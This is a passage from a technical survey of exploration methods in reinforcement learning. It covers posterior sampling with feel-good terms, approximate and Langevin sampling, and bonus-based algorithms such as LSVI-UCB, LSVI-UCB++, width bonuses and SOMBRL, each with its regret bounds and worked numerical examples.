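On the right, the action and the function are independent draws. The sum is then an ordinary regression error: how badly a fresh draw from the posterior predicts the reward of the action played. The posterior's total weight shrinks whenever its members predict badly. Since the true function starts with weight $1/N$, these losses can add up to only about $\ln N$, apart from a term that grows with $\lambda$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most $4\lambda(A+2)K+\ln N/\lambda$, and the best $\lambda$ makes this

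$$4\sqrt{(A+2)K\ln N}.$$

In the example, that is about 30,000. If rewards are linear in $d$ features, $d$ replaces $A$ and the bound is of order $d\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier worst-case bounds for plain Thompson sampling are of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt K$.

These bounds hold in expectation, so individual runs could be much worse. Markov's inequality turns them into bounds that hold with probability $1-\delta$, but multiplies them by $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 for $\delta=0.001$. Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, replace this factor with an additive term. In the linear case, with a suitable prior, regret is at most of order $d\sqrt K\log(2K)+\sqrt K\log(1/\delta)$, and $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 7 for the same $\delta$. They bound the expected exponential of the losses left over after decoupling, using proof ideas developed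 partly by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The usual confidence-set argument does not work here because a set that contains the truth need not contain the draw. The result covers one-step problems, and the extension to longer horizons is open.

### Posteriors over value functions and models

With longer horizons, the squared reward error becomes a squared temporal-difference error. This brings back the variance problem that GOLF solves by subtracting the best fit, and Zhang avoids it by assuming deterministic transitions. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, allow random transitions. With $L_h$ as in GOLF, their posterior is

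$$p(f\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;e^{\lambda\max_af_1(s_1,a)}\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{p_0^h(f_h)\,e^{-\eta L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})}}{\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p_0^h}\big[e^{-\eta L_h(g,f_{h+1})}\big]}.$$

The denominator serves the same purpose as the subtraction in GOLF. Its logarithm, divided by $-\eta$, is a smoothed minimum of $L_h(g,f_{h+1})$ over all $g$, so a candidate's weight depends on how much worse it fits its own targets than the best-fitting functions do. Under completeness, the variance of the next state's value cancels.

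For a finite, realizable and complete class with values at most 1, the expected regret is of order $\sqrt{HdK\log|\mathcal F|}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension. This worst-case bound has the same $\sqrt K$ rate as GOLF's. Dann and colleagues conclude that optimism has no statistical advantage over posterior sampling in these settings, but they know of no efficient way to draw from the posterior.

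For model classes, Agarwal and Zhang proposed an optimistic posterior in 2022 that scores each model by the likelihood of the observed transitions. It needs no such denominator because it scores every model on the same data. The same year, Zhong and colleagues, who introduced the generalized eluder coefficient, gave a posterior-sampling scheme that covers both value functions and models. All these results concern sample efficiency and assume that the agent can draw exactly from the posterior.

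*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) uses posterior sampling when the agent sees no rewards. A person compares two trajectories and prefers the first with probability $\Phi(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1))$, where $r(\tau)$ is a trajectory's total reward and $\Phi$ is an increasing function. In each episode the agent draws a Q-function and plays its greedy policy, and the person compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous episode's policy. The Bayesian regret is of order $H\sqrt{dK\beta}$, where $d$ is again a Bellman eluder dimension and $\beta$ grows with the size of an enlarged function class.

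This bound has three limitations. To compute a candidate's rewards, the agent must know the transition probabilities or estimate them from visit counts, which are useless if states rarely recur. The logarithm of the enlarged class's size can also grow in proportion to $K$, which makes the bound linear in $K$. And $\sqrt\beta$ is proportional to a constant $\kappa$, where $1/\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope of $\Phi$. For the logistic curve, $\kappa$ must be about $e^H$, or 22,000 for $H=10$, rather than the 2 that Feng and Fu give, because the curve is very flat at reward differences near $H$.

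### Why the sample is hard to draw

Drawing from a posterior is easy when it has a standard form. With linear rewards, Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian, and the agent can sample from it with a little matrix algebra. For a general class, the formulas above give only relative weights. To turn them into probabilities, the agent must divide by the normalising constant, which is the sum of the weights over the whole class.

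Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the sum. They start from a candidate and make many small random changes. They use only ratios of weights, so the normalising constant cancels. But the denominators in the value-function posterior do not cancel, because each depends on $f_{h+1}$. To compare two candidates for $f_{h+1}$, the sampler must compute an average over all of $\mathcal F_h$ for each, just as GOLF must run a separate regression for each candidate.

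Without the optimism term, the agent could avoid this problem by drawing $f_H$ first, then $f_{H-1}$ given $f_H$, and so on backwards, with one Bayesian regression per step. This would work because each fraction in the product is a proper probability distribution for $f_h$ given $f_{h+1}$. The factor $e^{\lambda\max_af_1(s_1,a)}$ rules this out, because it gives more weight to later-step functions that make a high $f_1$ plausible. The agent could still draw backwards and keep each draw with a probability proportional to that factor. But with $K=10^6$, $H=10$, $d=20$ and a million candidates, the recommended $\lambda$ is about 68. If $\max_af_1(s_1,a)$ is 0.5 for most draws and the highest possible return is 1, the agent keeps fewer than one in $10^{14}$ of those draws.

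Separated modes also make sampling hard. The two earlier candidates both satisfy the Bellman equation at an action leading to $s'$, but disagree about which action is better at $s'$. Their average has a Bellman error of 0.5, so with $\eta=0.1$ its weight after 1,000 visits is $e^{-25}$ times theirs, or about $10^{-11}$. If the class connects the two candidates only through such averages, a sampler that moves in small steps will almost never move between them, and more data make this even less likely.

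The feel-good term can create separate modes even in a linear problem. Standard guarantees for these samplers require a log-concave density, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere and so has a single peak. The feel-good term adds a maximum of linear functions to the log-density, and such a maximum curves upwards. Suppose there is one parameter $\theta$ with a standard Gaussian posterior, and two actions with predicted rewards $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The feel-good factor is $e^{\lambda|\theta|}$, which splits the single peak at zero into peaks at $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. For $\lambda=5$, the density at zero is lower than at the peaks by a factor of about 270,000.

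### Small errors that cause linear regret

Sampling from an approximate posterior does not guarantee low regret. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) study a problem with two actions and an approximate posterior $Q$ that stays within a fixed small divergence of the true posterior $P$ in every round. They prove that there are two ways regret can still be linear.

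In the first case, the agent explores too much. Suppose that, given the data, $P$ puts almost all its probability on action 1 being better, but sampling from $Q$ still leads the agent to play action 2 with probability 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is only about 0.01, yet the agent keeps playing the worse action once every hundred rounds on average, indefinitely.

In the second failure, the agent explores too little. Suppose action 1 is better, but $P$ gives action 2 a 99% chance of being best and $Q$ always plays action 2. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, is again about 0.01. If the rewards of action 2 carry no information about which action is better, $P$ never changes and the error never grows. Occasional random actions fix this failure but not the first. The probability of a random action can fall to zero, as long as the agent tries every action infinitely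 often.

In simulations with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a misleading prior, widening the posterior's standard deviations by a factor of 4.5 and shrinking them to 0.3 of their size each raised the regret over 100 rounds.

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, show that linear Thompson sampling keeps its $d^{3/2}\sqrt K$ rate, with a larger constant, if two suitable divergences are bounded at once, even if the approximation error never vanishes. Roughly, one divergence limits the weight that $Q$ puts on candidates the data have ruled out, and the other ensures that $Q$ puts enough weight on plausible ones. Popular approximations such as variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually minimise only one divergence.

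### Randomised value iteration and perturbed rewards

Some methods give up on the exact posterior and add noise to a regression. Randomised least-squares value iteration, which Osband, Van Roy and Wen proposed in 2016, works backwards from the last step with linear functions. At step $h$ it fits $\hat\theta_h$ to the targets $r_h+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')$, and then draws

$$\tilde\theta_h\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_h,\;\sigma^2\Sigma_h^{-1}\big).$$

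The noise is largest in the directions with the least data. Because the noisy $f_{h+1}$ enters the targets for step $h$, uncertainty about later steps also affects earlier actions. Each step requires one linear regression and one Gaussian draw.

Perturbing the rewards, a method Ishfaq and co-authors analysed in 2021, produces nearly the same noise without using the matrix $\Sigma_h$. The agent adds independent Gaussian noise $\xi_i$ to every recorded reward and refits. In the linear case, this shifts the estimate by $\Sigma_h^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i\xi_i$, which has covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma_h^{-1}$ apart from the effect of regularisation. The agent can refit with any regression method, including neural network training.

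For some function classes, adding noise to past data cannot replace optimism. In the example with a million candidates, all candidates predict the same reward for action 1, so perturbing that action's rewards does not make the true candidate more likely. The 2021 work includes a regret bound for general classes that is polynomial in $H$ and the eluder dimension, but it assumes that the perturbed estimates are optimistic often enough. The more explicit bounds are for linear MDPs.

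### Langevin sampling

Langevin methods turn gradient descent into a sampler by adding noise to each update:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\tau\nabla L(w)+\sqrt{2\tau}\,\xi,\qquad\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

When the step size $\tau$ is small, the distribution of $w$ after many updates approaches one proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$. If $L$ is the negative log-posterior, $w$ is then an approximate posterior sample, and computing it requires only gradients. An underdamped variant adds momentum and often converges faster.

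Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling*, combine these samplers with the feel-good term. For general complete classes, they prove that regret is at most the bound for exact sampling plus a term for sampling errors. If $\delta_k$ is the total variation distance between the target posterior and the actual draw in episode $k$, the extra term is of order

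$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{k}{\lambda}+1\Big)\delta_k,$$

with factors of $H$ and the value range omitted. Since $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt K$, errors of order $1/k$ keep this term at order $\sqrt K$, up to the omitted factors. The sampler must therefore become more accurate as data accumulate. The theorem does not say how to achieve this for general classes, and they control the errors only for linear MDPs.

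Here is how the bounds for linear MDPs compare when each step's reward is at most 1, leaving out logarithms:

| Method | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised least-squares value iteration | $d^2H^{5/2}\sqrt K$ | polynomial time |
| Perturbed rewards | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | polynomial time |
| Langevin sampling without the feel-good term | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | polynomial if the loss is well-conditioned |
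| Conditional posterior sampling (Dann and colleagues) | $dH^2\sqrt K$ | no efficient sampler known |
| Langevin sampling with the feel-good term | $dH^2\sqrt K$ | polynomial if the loss is well-conditioned |

Ishfaq and colleagues list conditional posterior sampling with an extra factor of $\sqrt H$, but they count $T$ in steps, whereas the original bound counts it in episodes. The last two rows agree once $T$ is in the same units.

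The result in the last row holds only if the squared loss is strongly convex and the ratio of its largest to smallest curvature is at most $\kappa$. The total number of gradient evaluations is then of order $\kappa^3K^3H^3/d$ for the basic sampler and $\kappa^{3/2}K^2H^2/\sqrt d$ for the underdamped one. With $K=10^4$, $H=10$, $d=20$ and $\kappa=1$, these are about $5\times10^{13}$ and $2\times10^9$. A learning agent visits some directions far more often than others, so $\kappa$ can grow with $K$. The condition also covers only the squared loss, but the posterior for the first step includes the feel-good term as well.

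The algorithm also draws the steps in reverse order and adds optimism only at step 1. The posterior of Dann and colleagues shifts the later steps towards optimism too, so the two distributions differ even when every draw is exact. A guarantee for one therefore does not necessarily hold for the other.

The method does well in neural network experiments with far fewer updates than the theory requires. Ishfaq and colleagues tested it on chains of up to 100 states, with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. The underdamped version with the feel-good term, using four sampler updates at a time, came close to the best possible return at every chain length, while the returns of the older methods fell sharply as the chain grew. The Langevin methods used a single update at a time on eight Atari games that are hard to explore, where they were competitive with established algorithms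 and did particularly well on Gravitar and Venture. No regret bound applies to these runs, because nobody has shown how close one or four noisy updates bring a network's parameters to a posterior draw.

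## Exploration bonuses in place of a global search

GOLF has to find a single candidate whose values at all steps fit the data and together promise the highest return. An exploration bonus makes the agent optimistic one step at a time instead. The agent works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it already has an estimate $V_{h+1}$ of what each next state is worth, so it fits one function to fixed targets and adds a bonus $b_h$ to cover the possible error:

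$$\hat f_h=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F_h}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal D_h}\big(f(s,a)-r-V_{h+1}(s')\big)^2,\qquad Q_h=\min\{\hat f_h+b_h,\,H\},\qquad V_h(s)=\max_aQ_h(s,a).$$

Planning an episode therefore takes $H$ regressions and no search over a confidence set.

Suppose the bonus is large enough, so that $\hat f_h$ is within $b_h(s,a)$ of the true mean of its targets at every state and action. If $V_{h+1}$ is nowhere below $V_{h+1}^\star$, then $Q_h$ is nowhere below $Q_h^\star$, and by induction the estimates are optimistic at every step. Since $Q_h$ exceeds the true mean by at most $2b_h$, the same cancellation as in the GOLF proof gives

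$$V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

An episode's regret is at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses along the agent's trajectory, and the bonuses shrink as data accumulate.

This method makes the estimates optimistic in every state, whereas GOLF needs optimism only in the initial state. The bonuses in different states also may not all match a single candidate, as with the separate choices of $\theta$ in the two-gates example. The method is faster to compute, but it therefore tends to have higher regret and, for general classes, requires stronger assumptions.

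### LSVI-UCB in linear MDPs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used bonuses to obtain the first algorithm for linear MDPs with both polynomial running time and polynomial sample complexity, without a simulator. They call it LSVI-UCB, for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. In a linear MDP the transition probabilities are $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(\cdot)$ for known features $\phi$ and unknown measures $\mu_h$. For any function $V$,

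$$\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]=\phi(s,a)^\top\int V\,d\mu_h,$$

which is linear in the features however irregular $V$ is. A linear regression can therefore fit targets that already contain bonuses from later steps.

The bonus is $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over past data at step $h$. The quantity $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ acts as an effective number of observations in the direction $\phi$. For example, if each state-action pair has its own one-hot feature vector, a pair visited 99 times has a bonus of $\beta/10$.

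$\beta$ is of order $dH$ because the agent computes $V_{h+1}$ from data that include the next states in the regression. The error bound therefore has to hold for every value function that the algorithm might produce. Each such function is described by $d$ regression weights and about $d^2$ numbers for the matrix in the bonus, so the log covering number is about $d^2$. If $V_{h+1}$ were fixed in advance, a $\beta$ of order $H\sqrt d$ would cover the regression error.

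By the determinant argument for linear functions, the square roots $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ at one step add up to about $\sqrt{dK}$ over $K$ episodes. Multiplying by $\beta$ and by the number of steps gives regret of order

$$dH\cdot H\cdot\sqrt{dK}=d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$$

when each step's reward is at most 1. With $d=20$, $H=10$ and all constants and logarithms set to 1, this falls below the trivial bound $HK$ after 800,000 episodes.

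The running time is of order $d^2AHK^2$, which doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows with the square of $K$ because the agent re-evaluates all earlier next states in every episode. With ten actions and a million episodes, that is $4\times10^{16}$ operations, which would take about 15 months at a billion per second.

Jin and colleagues also allow transitions and rewards that are only approximately linear. If the error is at most $\zeta$ (in total variation distance for the transitions), the regret bound grows by $\zeta dH^2K$, up to logarithmic factors. For $\zeta=0.001$ in the example, the added term is 2 per episode out of a possible 10, and more data do not reduce it.

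Regret can also grow much more slowly than $\sqrt K$ if the best action in every state is better than the others by a fixed margin. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that the regret of LSVI-UCB then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies the same question for a slightly modified version of the newer LSVI-UCB++.

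### Nearly optimal regret with LSVI-UCB++

The best possible regret rate for linear MDPs is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, and LSVI-UCB's bound exceeds it by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022) remove this factor with LSVI-UCB++ in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*.

They save a factor of $\sqrt H$ by weighting each observation in the regression by the inverse of its estimated variance, so noisy transitions count less. As in the second-order bounds for model-based methods, the variances of the next-state values over an episode sum to order $H^2$ in expectation, rather than $H^3$.

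Splitting the estimated value $V_{h+1}$ into the optimal value $V_{h+1}^\star$ and the remainder $V_{h+1}-V_{h+1}^\star$ saves a factor of $\sqrt d$. The optimal value does not depend on the data, so its part of the regression error needs no covering argument. The remainder still needs one, but it shrinks as the estimate improves. The agent cannot observe the remainder, so it also computes a pessimistic estimate by subtracting bonuses and uses the difference between the two estimates as an upper bound on the remainder.

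The weight of an observation stays fixed once the agent records it, so the remainder must not grow later. LSVI-UCB++ ensures this by taking the minimum of the new and old value estimates. A minimum over a million functions takes a million times as many numbers to describe as a single function, which is too many for the covering argument. The algorithm therefore updates its values only when the determinant of the weighted feature matrix at some step has doubled. This happens at most about $dH\log(KH^2)$ times, or 3,700 times in a million episodes for $d=20$ and $H=10$.

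Rare updates also reduce the running time to $d^4H^3AK$, up to logarithmic factors. This is linear in $K$ and about 25 times lower than for LSVI-UCB in the example.

The full regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8$. With $d=20$, $H=10$ and constants and logarithms again set to 1, the second term is about $10^{17}$, and the older bound for LSVI-UCB is smaller than this one until about $2\times10^{26}$ episodes. The result settles the best rate for very large $K$, but does not show that the new algorithm is better at any realistic number of episodes.

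Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, had announced the same rate a few months earlier, but their proof contained an error in how it kept the estimates monotone. They later fixed the proof by adopting the rare updates of LSVI-UCB++.

### Width bonuses for general classes

For a general class there is no feature matrix from which to compute a bonus. Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, use disagreement instead. After the regression at step $h$, they take all functions that nearly agree with the fit on past data and define the bonus as the largest difference between any two of them:

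$$b_h(s,a)=\max_{f,f'\in\mathcal C_h}\big(f(s,a)-f'(s,a)\big),\qquad\mathcal C_h=\Big\{f\in\mathcal F_h:\sum_{(s_i,a_i)\in\mathcal D_h}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-\hat f_h(s_i,a_i)\big)^2\le\beta\Big\}.$$

Suppose two functions remain. Both assign 0.5 to action 1, but one assigns 0.4 to action 2 and the other assigns 1. The bonus is then 0 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2. For linear functions, $\mathcal C_h$ is an ellipsoid and the width is $2\sqrt\beta\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, which is the LSVI-UCB bonus up to a constant.

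Unlike in GOLF, the targets are already fixed here, so $\mathcal C_h$ depends on a single fit. Computing the bonus still requires solving a constrained optimisation problem, but only for one step and one state-action pair, and repeated weighted regression can approximate the solution.

Consider functions $g(x)=\theta x$ with a current fit of $\theta=0$, 100 observations at $x=1$, and $\beta=4$. The confidence set contains every $\theta$ with $100\theta^2\le4$, or $-0.2\le\theta\le0.2$, so its width at $x=1$ is 0.4. To find the upper end by regression, we add an artificial observation at the query point $x=1$ with a target of 1 and weight $w$. Minimising $100\theta^2+w(\theta-1)^2$ gives $\theta=w/(100+w)$. A weight of 10 gives $\theta\approx0.09$, which is inside the set, and a weight of 100 gives $\theta=0.5$, which is outside. Repeated halving leads to $w=25$ and $\theta=0.2$. A second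 search with a target of −1 finds the lower end.

If the class is convex, the number of regressions grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. In a non-convex class, a small increase in $w$ can make the solution jump from inside the set to outside it, so this simple search may miss the true width.

### What the class must contain

Completeness covers only the backups of candidates. With bonuses, the agent backs up $\max_a(\hat f_{h+1}+b_{h+1})$, and $\hat f_{h+1}+b_{h+1}$ need not be a candidate. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that $\mathcal F$ contains the backup $r+\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$ of every function $V$ with values between 0 and $H$. In *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) call this condition closedness to distinguish it from completeness.

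The closedness assumption is strong. For any state $x$, let $V$ be $H$ at $x$ and 0 elsewhere. The class must then contain the function $r(s,a)+H\,P(x\mid s,a)$. A value class that satisfies closedness can therefore express all the transition probabilities, including those that do not affect the reward, even though value-based methods were meant to avoid having to model them.

Linear MDPs satisfy closedness, but linear Bellman completeness does not imply it. In principle, the proofs need closedness only for the value functions that the algorithm can produce, as Jin and colleagues point out for LSVI-UCB. However, one would have to know this set of functions before collecting any data.

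### Sensitivity sampling

Width bonuses also make the value functions harder to cover. A linear bonus depends on the data only through a $d\times d$ matrix, but a general width bonus depends on the entire dataset of up to $KH$ state-action pairs. Describing it can take about $KH\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal S\mathcal A}$ units of information, where $\mathcal N_{\mathcal S\mathcal A}$ is the covering number of the set of state-action pairs. The radius $\beta$ would then grow in proportion to $K$, and the bonuses would not shrink enough for sublinear regret.

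Wang and colleagues solve this by computing the bonus from a small weighted sample of the data. They choose the sample according to the sensitivity of each pair $z$ in the dataset $\mathcal Z$,

$$\mathrm{sens}(z)=\max_{f,f'}\frac{(f(z)-f'(z))^2}{\sum_{z'\in\mathcal Z}(f(z')-f'(z'))^2},$$

where the maximum excludes pairs of functions that almost agree on all the data. The sensitivity is the largest share of the total squared disagreement that $z$ can account for. They keep each pair with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and give it a weight equal to one over that probability, so that the sample preserves all distances between functions on average.

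Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 visits to one state-action pair and a single visit to another, and the function class allows any values at both. Each of the 1,000 visits has sensitivity 1/1000, and the single visit has sensitivity 1. Sensitivity sampling keeps the single visit and only a few of the others. A uniform sample of 1% would probably lose the only information about the second pair.

Wang and colleagues prove that the sensitivities add up to at most the eluder dimension $d_E$, up to logarithmic factors, with a binning argument like the one in the counting lemma. The sample therefore contains only about $d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal F}$ distinct pairs, where $\mathcal N_{\mathcal F}$ is the covering number of the class. If each step's reward is at most 1 and the transitions are the same at every step, the regret is of order

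$$d_E\sqrt{H^3K\,\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal F}\,\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal S\mathcal A}},$$

again up to logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm draws a new sample from the full dataset in every episode, which takes a lot of computation. Kong and colleagues instead build the sample online. When a new state-action pair arrives, they compute its sensitivity relative to the current sample and decide at random whether to add it. They prove that distances between functions on the sample stay within a constant factor of those on the full data. If the sample hasn't changed, the agent has learned little new, so it keeps its old policy.

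Let $d$ be the largest of the eluder dimension and the two log covering numbers. The policy changes at most about $d^2H$ times, so the agent needs about $d^2H^2$ regressions on the full dataset. For $d=20$ and $H=10$, this is about 40,000 regressions, compared with ten million if the agent refits all ten steps in each of a million episodes. The agent also solves many regressions on the sample to compute sensitivities and the bonuses of the actions it considers, but the sample has only about $d^2$ distinct pairs per step. If regression time is proportional to dataset size, the total running time is linear in $K$, whereas the earlier algorithm needs at least order $K^2$.

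These oracle-efficient guarantees do not contradict the hardness results, because the hard environments with linear $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ need not satisfy closedness, and the hard block MDPs have no guaranteed bound on the eluder dimension.

Kong and colleagues also apply their sampling to GOLF, which needs only completeness and realizability. This reduces the number of searches for the most optimistic candidate from $K$ to about $d^2H$ and keeps regret of the same order. But each search is as hard as before, and they assume an oracle that solves it. Of their two regret bounds, the one with bonuses is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal S\mathcal A}}$ for the same dimension $d_E$. This factor is 20 if $d_E$ and $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal S\mathcal A}$ are both 20.

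### VOQL and MQL-UCB

*VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022), short for "variance-weighted optimistic Q-learning", extends variance weighting to general function classes with bounded eluder dimension. It uses weighted regressions to compute upper and lower bounds on the optimal value function, and it runs efficiently given a regression oracle. To keep its variance estimates valid, it maintains an additional, even more optimistic value function, and its policy can depend on earlier events in the episode as well as the current state.

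For linear functions and total reward at most 1, VOQL has regret of order $d\sqrt{HK}+d^6H^5$. The algorithm appeared in the same month as LSVI-UCB++, and the two leading terms agree after rescaling the rewards. This is how the bounds for linear MDPs compare when each step's reward is at most 1, without constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Leading term | Remaining term | Episodes until the bound beats LSVI-UCB's ($d=20$, $H=10$) |
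|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | none | |
| LSVI-UCB++ | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | $d^7H^8$ | $2\times10^{26}$ |
| VOQL | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | $d^6H^6$ | $6\times10^{19}$ |

*A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines variance weighting with rare policy updates for general function classes. A general class has no determinant whose doubling could trigger an update, so the algorithm, MQL-UCB, adds up the uncertainty of the data collected since the last update and recomputes its policy when the sum passes a threshold. If the eluder dimension and the log covering number are both about $d$ and total reward is at most 1, its regret is of order $d\sqrt{HK}$ for large $K$, with about $dH$ policy switches. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is 200 switches for $d=20$ and $H=10$, compared with 4,000 for online sub-sampling. Fewer switches also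 help when each new policy must pass a safety check before use, as in medicine.

### Bonuses for learned dynamics

Agents that control robots and other physical systems with continuous states and actions often learn a model of how the system moves. Suppose the next state is $m^\star(s,a)$ plus noise, and the learned model predicts a mean $\mu_k(s,a)$ with an error bar $\sigma_k(s,a)$ for each coordinate. Optimistic planning then has to search jointly over all policies and all functions within the error bars.

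Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed a way to simplify this search in 2020, with an algorithm called H-UCRL. They let the planner choose where within the error bars the next state falls:

$$s_{h+1}=\mu_k(s_h,a_h)+\beta_k\,\sigma_k(s_h,a_h)\odot\eta_h+\text{noise},\qquad\eta_h\in[-1,1]^{d_s}.$$

Here $d_s$ is the number of state coordinates, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\beta_k$ makes the error bars wide enough to contain the truth with high probability. The planner treats $\eta_h$ as a second, "hallucinated" action, so ordinary planning methods apply, but this adds $d_s$ action coordinates. A standard simulated humanoid has 67 state coordinates and 21 controls, so the planner must choose 88 numbers at every step.

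Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid the extra actions. Their agent plans with the mean prediction alone and receives a bonus wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^Hr(s_h,a_h)+\lambda_k\big\|\sigma_k(s_h,a_h)\big\|\Big],\qquad s_{h+1}=\mu_k(s_h,a_h)+\text{noise}.$$

The bonus is part of the reward, so any planner or policy optimiser for a known model can use it.

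The main theorem assumes continuous dynamics and policies, bounded rewards, and independent Gaussian noise of known size $\sigma$. It also assumes that $m^\star$ has bounded norm in the function space of a known kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. The agent can then model $m^\star$ with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian regression method with closed-form formulas for its mean and error bars.

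Under these assumptions, the return of any policy under the mean model differs from its true return by at most $\lambda_k$ times the total uncertainty the policy encounters. The objective is therefore an upper bound on the true return of every policy, and its maximum is optimistic. The bound on the difference in returns depends on the Gaussian noise. A small error in the predicted mean shifts a Gaussian distribution only slightly relative to its width, so the expected future value changes by at most the value range times a multiple of the error divided by $\sigma$. Since $\lambda_k$ must grow like $1/\sigma$, the required bonuses are largest when the system is nearly deterministic.

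The regret is of order $H^3\Gamma_K^{3/2}\sqrt K$, where the information gain $\Gamma_K$ measures how much $K$ episodes can reveal about the dynamics. For linear kernels, $\Gamma_K$ is of order $d\log K$, where $d$ is the total number of state and control coordinates. For the common squared exponential kernel, it is of order $(\log K)^{d+1}$, which is sublinear in $K$ but grows quickly with $d$. With $d=4$ and all other factors set to 1, the regret bound exceeds $K$ until about $10^{27}$ episodes. For rougher Matérn kernels with smoothness $\nu$, $\Gamma_K$ grows like $K^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, so the regret bound is sublinear only if $\nu>d$.

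A bound by Kakade and colleagues for full optimistic planning is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\Gamma_K}$. SOMBRL's bound has this extra factor because the agent also predicts its future bonuses with the wrong model. Sukhija and colleagues prove similar bounds for discounted rewards and for learning in one uninterrupted run. All of these bounds assume that the planner finds the best policy for the modified reward, which is itself hard for general nonlinear dynamics.

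In experiments with Gaussian processes on two small control tasks, SOMBRL performed better than H-UCRL, which needed about three times as much computing time. Sukhija and colleagues also added the bonus to existing deep learning methods. In the state-based tasks, they measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. On tasks with rare rewards, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, the version with the bonus succeeded where methods without it failed. With images as input, it matched the established algorithm Dreamer on most tasks, and it earned reward on the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer earned none.

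They also trained a remote-controlled car to park by drifting. The agent with bonuses learned the manoeuvre in 20 real-world episodes. Without bonuses, the same method succeeded in only one of five attempts and in the others learned to stay still. The regret bounds do not cover the experiments with neural networks, where Sukhija and colleagues treated $\lambda_k$ as a tuning parameter instead of computing it from the theorem.

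### LinUCB without valid confidence sets

Tuning a bonus in this way often makes it too small to guarantee optimism. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, prove that this need not lead to linear regret in one-step problems with linear rewards. They study LinUCB with an arbitrary bonus weight $\alpha>0$. The agent plays the action $x$ from a fixed set that maximises

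$$\hat\theta^\top x+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}.$$

The usual proof needs $\alpha$ to be at least some $\alpha_0$ of order $\sqrt{d\log K}$, so that the ellipsoid of radius $\alpha$ around $\hat\theta$ contains the true parameter. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that, for any fixed $\alpha$, regret is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac Mm\cdot\frac{\alpha^2+\alpha_0^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{dK},$$

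up to iterated logarithms, provided that the action set has a smoothly curved boundary. The ratio $M/m$ measures how uneven the curvature is and equals 1 for balls and ellipsoids.

The curvature of the action set plays the role of optimism. On a ball, the best action for a parameter points in the same direction as the parameter, so shifting the optimistic parameter slightly also shifts the action. The bonus tilts the action towards poorly explored directions, and the amount of data in the least explored direction grows at least like $\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. The estimation error then falls like $t^{-1/4}$. Near the best point of a curved boundary, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls like $t^{-1/2}$, and the total loss over $K$ rounds is of order $\sqrt K$.

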